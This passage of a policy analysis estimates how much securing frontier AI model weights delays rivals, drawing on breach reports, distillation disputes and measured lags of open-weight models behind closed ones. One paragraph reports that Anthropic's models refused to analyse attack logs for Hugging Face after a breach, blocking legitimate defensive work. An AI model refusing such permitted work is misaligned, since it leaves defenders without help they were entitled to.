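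No such theft seems to have come to light in 2026 either. The nearest case is a pair of break-ins in October at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals took billing information, access credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. Two Chinese-language reports say they also took a few customers' model weights, which 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes as unfinished and 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, as incomplete. There is no sign that any of these weights belonged to a frontier model. The break-ins appear to be part of a trade in stolen access to models, in which criminals are more interested in running models at someone else's expense than in having the models themselves. This can cost a victim $100,000 in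 a day.

A lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. An intelligence agency that copied a model would keep quiet about it, and the developer might never notice. If thieves had a 30% chance of stealing each of ten leading models, and each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 20% chance that no thefts became public. If each theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, that figure would rise to about 74%.

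### Other routes from the leader to everyone else

Some developers publish their weights, where anyone can download them for free. Guarding a closed model becomes less useful when a competitor publishes one that is just as good, because a criminal can use that one instead of stealing.

Distillation needs only a very large number of the model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard method.

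People disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American government is trying to restrict distillation and Chinese developers want credit for their own research.

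Individual cases of distillation are also hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers alone can't prove distillation, because models trained on similar data may resemble each other.

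Algorithmic insights can leak even more easily than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors for them in nine categories, compared with the 38 that RAND had listed for weights. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an insight. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for months wouldn't stop someone who remembers how the model was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method.

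Capabilities also spread when researchers take their skills to new employers and when rival labs work out the same methods independently. These two routes are hard to measure separately because a company that catches up rarely explains how.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | Does weight security stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The exact model | Chips to run it | Yes, if it is strong enough for the attacker |
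| Open release | A published model, usually somewhat behind the best | Chips to run it | No |
| Distillation | An imitation of the model's answers | Access to the model, and a model of its own to train | No |
| Leaked insights | Methods | Data, chips and a training run | Only where the same controls happen to cover them |
| Staff moves | Skills and experience | Data, chips and a training run | No |
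| Independent discovery | Whatever the researchers find | Research time, data, chips and a training run | No |

A rival state that fails to steal a model's weights may put more effort into distilling the model or recruiting the people who built it, which would reduce the delay from security.

### How far behind open-weight models are

We can measure most of these routes together by looking at how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. If theft is rare, this lag shows how quickly capabilities become available to everyone without theft, which we need to know to estimate what preventing a theft achieves.

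The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead on the index in at least 5% of repeated resamples of the benchmark scores. The average gap was six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

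*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which use a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November.

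Scores on general tests may not reflect dangerous abilities, so government testers have tested hacking separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, got similar results for GLM-5.2.

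| Who measured it | Ability | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months, or 6 for the best American model |

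Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. Some scores on that index come from only a few tests.

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and the models do worse on private ones. The post *how far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case Epoch AI's figure of four months would become nearly eight. Other, smaller errors make the gap look larger than it is. Some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers the models' scores, and AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models it tested.

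The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their weights. If Chinese developers stopped, the gap on Raschka's measure would start at Amazon's 177 days instead of Moonshot's 93, and preventing a theft would matter about twice as much.

### The expected delay

If open models match a model six months after its release, preventing its theft can delay other people's access to its capabilities by at most six months, because after that they can download something as good. If the theft would otherwise have happened with probability 0.3, the expected delay is at most $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ months.

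More generally, let $L$ be the number of months after release when others would match the model anyway, $t$ the month in which the theft would have happened, and $\Delta q$ the amount by which security reduces the chance of theft. Then

$$\text{expected delay} = \Delta q \times \max(0,\ L - t)$$

The expected delay of 1.8 months is based on the assumptions that the theft would otherwise have happened on release day and that security never fails. If the thief would have needed two months to get in, the expected delay falls to 1.2 months. It is also 1.2 months if the theft would have happened on release day but security only cuts its probability from 0.3 to 0.1.

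This delay applies to people who rely on published models, such as criminals and small governments. A state with strong AI companies of its own may have better models than those companies publish, so it would catch up sooner. If the thief keeps the copy secret, preventing the theft delays only the thief.

Stopping distillation would make weight security more valuable. If followers took 12 months to catch up without distillation, instead of six with it, the same reduction in theft would be worth 3.6 months of delay. Weight security also makes a ban on distillation more valuable, since the ban achieves little against a rival who can copy the weights.

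Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models are now so close to the frontier that it is no longer possible to keep strong hacking abilities in safe hands. This is a good reason not to expect weight security to keep a capability from criminals for years, but a delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. By late October, no open model had matched its score of 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index; GLM-5.3 scored 160.

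The months of delay help only if defenders use them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw early but takes weeks to deliver the fix can lose the advantage of the delay.

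### Unreleased models and automated research

The six-month limit applies to a model that is on sale. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic has done with Model 2, and outsiders cannot distil it during that time. If a model were finished four months before release and a thief could take it immediately, preventing the theft would delay others by up to ten months instead of six.

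If the developer never releases the model, others have to match it without seeing its answers. That might take them 12 to 24 months, the time assumed in the two-step race for building an equivalent research agent.

| When the theft would happen | When others would match the model anyway | Longest delay | Expected delay if theft had a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 6 months after release | 6 months | 1.8 months |
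| 2 months after release | 6 months after release | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| On completion, 4 months before release | 6 months after release | 10 months | 3 months |
| On completion of a model that is never released | 18 months after completion | 18 months | 5.4 months |

The chance of theft may differ between these cases. An internal model has fewer users and fewer outside connections, but a state would try harder to steal it.

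Delaying rivals matters even more when the model can automate AI research. If the model triples the pace of research, a leader that has it six months before a rival makes what would once have been 18 months of progress in that time. The rival may still be only six months behind, because it also speeds up once it has such a model, but the leader is much further ahead in the meantime. The delay can also grow longer than six months if followers normally use the leader's released models in their own research and the leader keeps its best research model to itself, because they then have to catch up with weaker tools.

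We can't tell from the published gaps how large this effect would be, because they are measured between released models. As Raschka points out, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### When running the model is the expensive part

Stolen weights may be worth less if each use of the model takes a lot of computing power. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers stop scaling up initial training and instead run models for much longer on each task. By his rule of thumb, using 100 times as much computing power per task improves a model about as much as using 25 times as much in training.

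A thief who steals such a model saves only the cost of training it. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the $78 million of computing that RAND cited for training GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million in two years. The thief would still have to pay to run the model. If that cost $1 billion, the $5 million saved would equal half a percent of it. Ord uses the same reasoning to argue that open-weight models become less useful and less dangerous if few people can afford to run them well.

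His scenario has come true only in part. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that letting models use more computing power per answer had brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning, but that more computing power in initial training was still improving models too. Developers can also use a model's long and costly reasoning to produce training data for the next model. The new weights then contain some of what that reasoning achieved, and a thief who takes them gets it without paying for the reasoning.

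Ord's argument is also weaker for small-scale misuse, because a criminal group doesn't need to serve millions of customers. One of AISI's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Even if a better model needed 100 times as much computing power, the attack would cost $8,500, which is little compared with what a successful ransomware attack can earn. The argument applies much better to a thief who wants to run thousands of copies to automate AI research, though a large state might be able to afford even that.

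Running costs also fall quickly. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model of similar hacking ability released five months later. Tasks that both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used advertised prices, so some of the difference may be profit margin rather than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

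Falling costs make misuse cheaper, but they also give thieves less reason to steal models. Better chips help a thief run an old stolen model, but when the savings come from newer, more efficient models, the thief may be better off downloading one of those instead.

### The benefits that slower diffusion withholds

Slowing the spread of capabilities also delays access for researchers, small companies and defenders. According to AISI, users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to a task and rely on them not to change, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

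Defenders have already benefited from open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

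Both arguments are about whether developers should publish weights, which is a separate decision from whether to protect the weights they keep secret. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published it, and security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have changed that. Hospitals and universities are also unlikely to run stolen models. Preventing theft therefore restricts criminals and hostile states much more than legitimate users.

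Weight security does deprive legitimate users of some benefits. After Meta's model leaked in 2023, hobbyists soon built software to run it on ordinary laptops, and many people who had never applied for access learned from the model. But developers can provide such benefits on purpose, by publishing older models or by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer filters. The refusals that Hugging Face ran into were caused by the filters, which a developer can fix without letting anyone copy its weights.

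### Slower growth or a wider margin?

Preventing theft mainly widens the leader's margin. The leader's next model normally arrives on the same date whether or not somebody else has a copy of the current one, so the best model is no worse. The would-be thief and anyone the thief would have supplied have less capable AI for a while, which temporarily lowers the total amount of AI capability in the world.

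The main exception is a thief that would have become a serious competitor at the frontier. For example, a leading lab might be equally likely to make its next major advance at any time between 8 and 16 months from now, which averages 12 months. If theft creates an equally strong second lab that works independently, the first of the two to succeed takes about 10.7 months on average. Preventing the theft therefore delays the advance by about 1.3 months on average. If the theft had only a 30% chance of happening, the expected delay is about 12 days.

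Few thieves have the chips and researchers to match a leading lab, and the leader already has close rivals. If two equal labs are already racing, a third brings the next advance forward by about three weeks. If the chance of theft is 30%, preventing it would therefore delay that advance by about six days on average. Preventing the same theft would make people who depend on published models wait 1.8 months longer.
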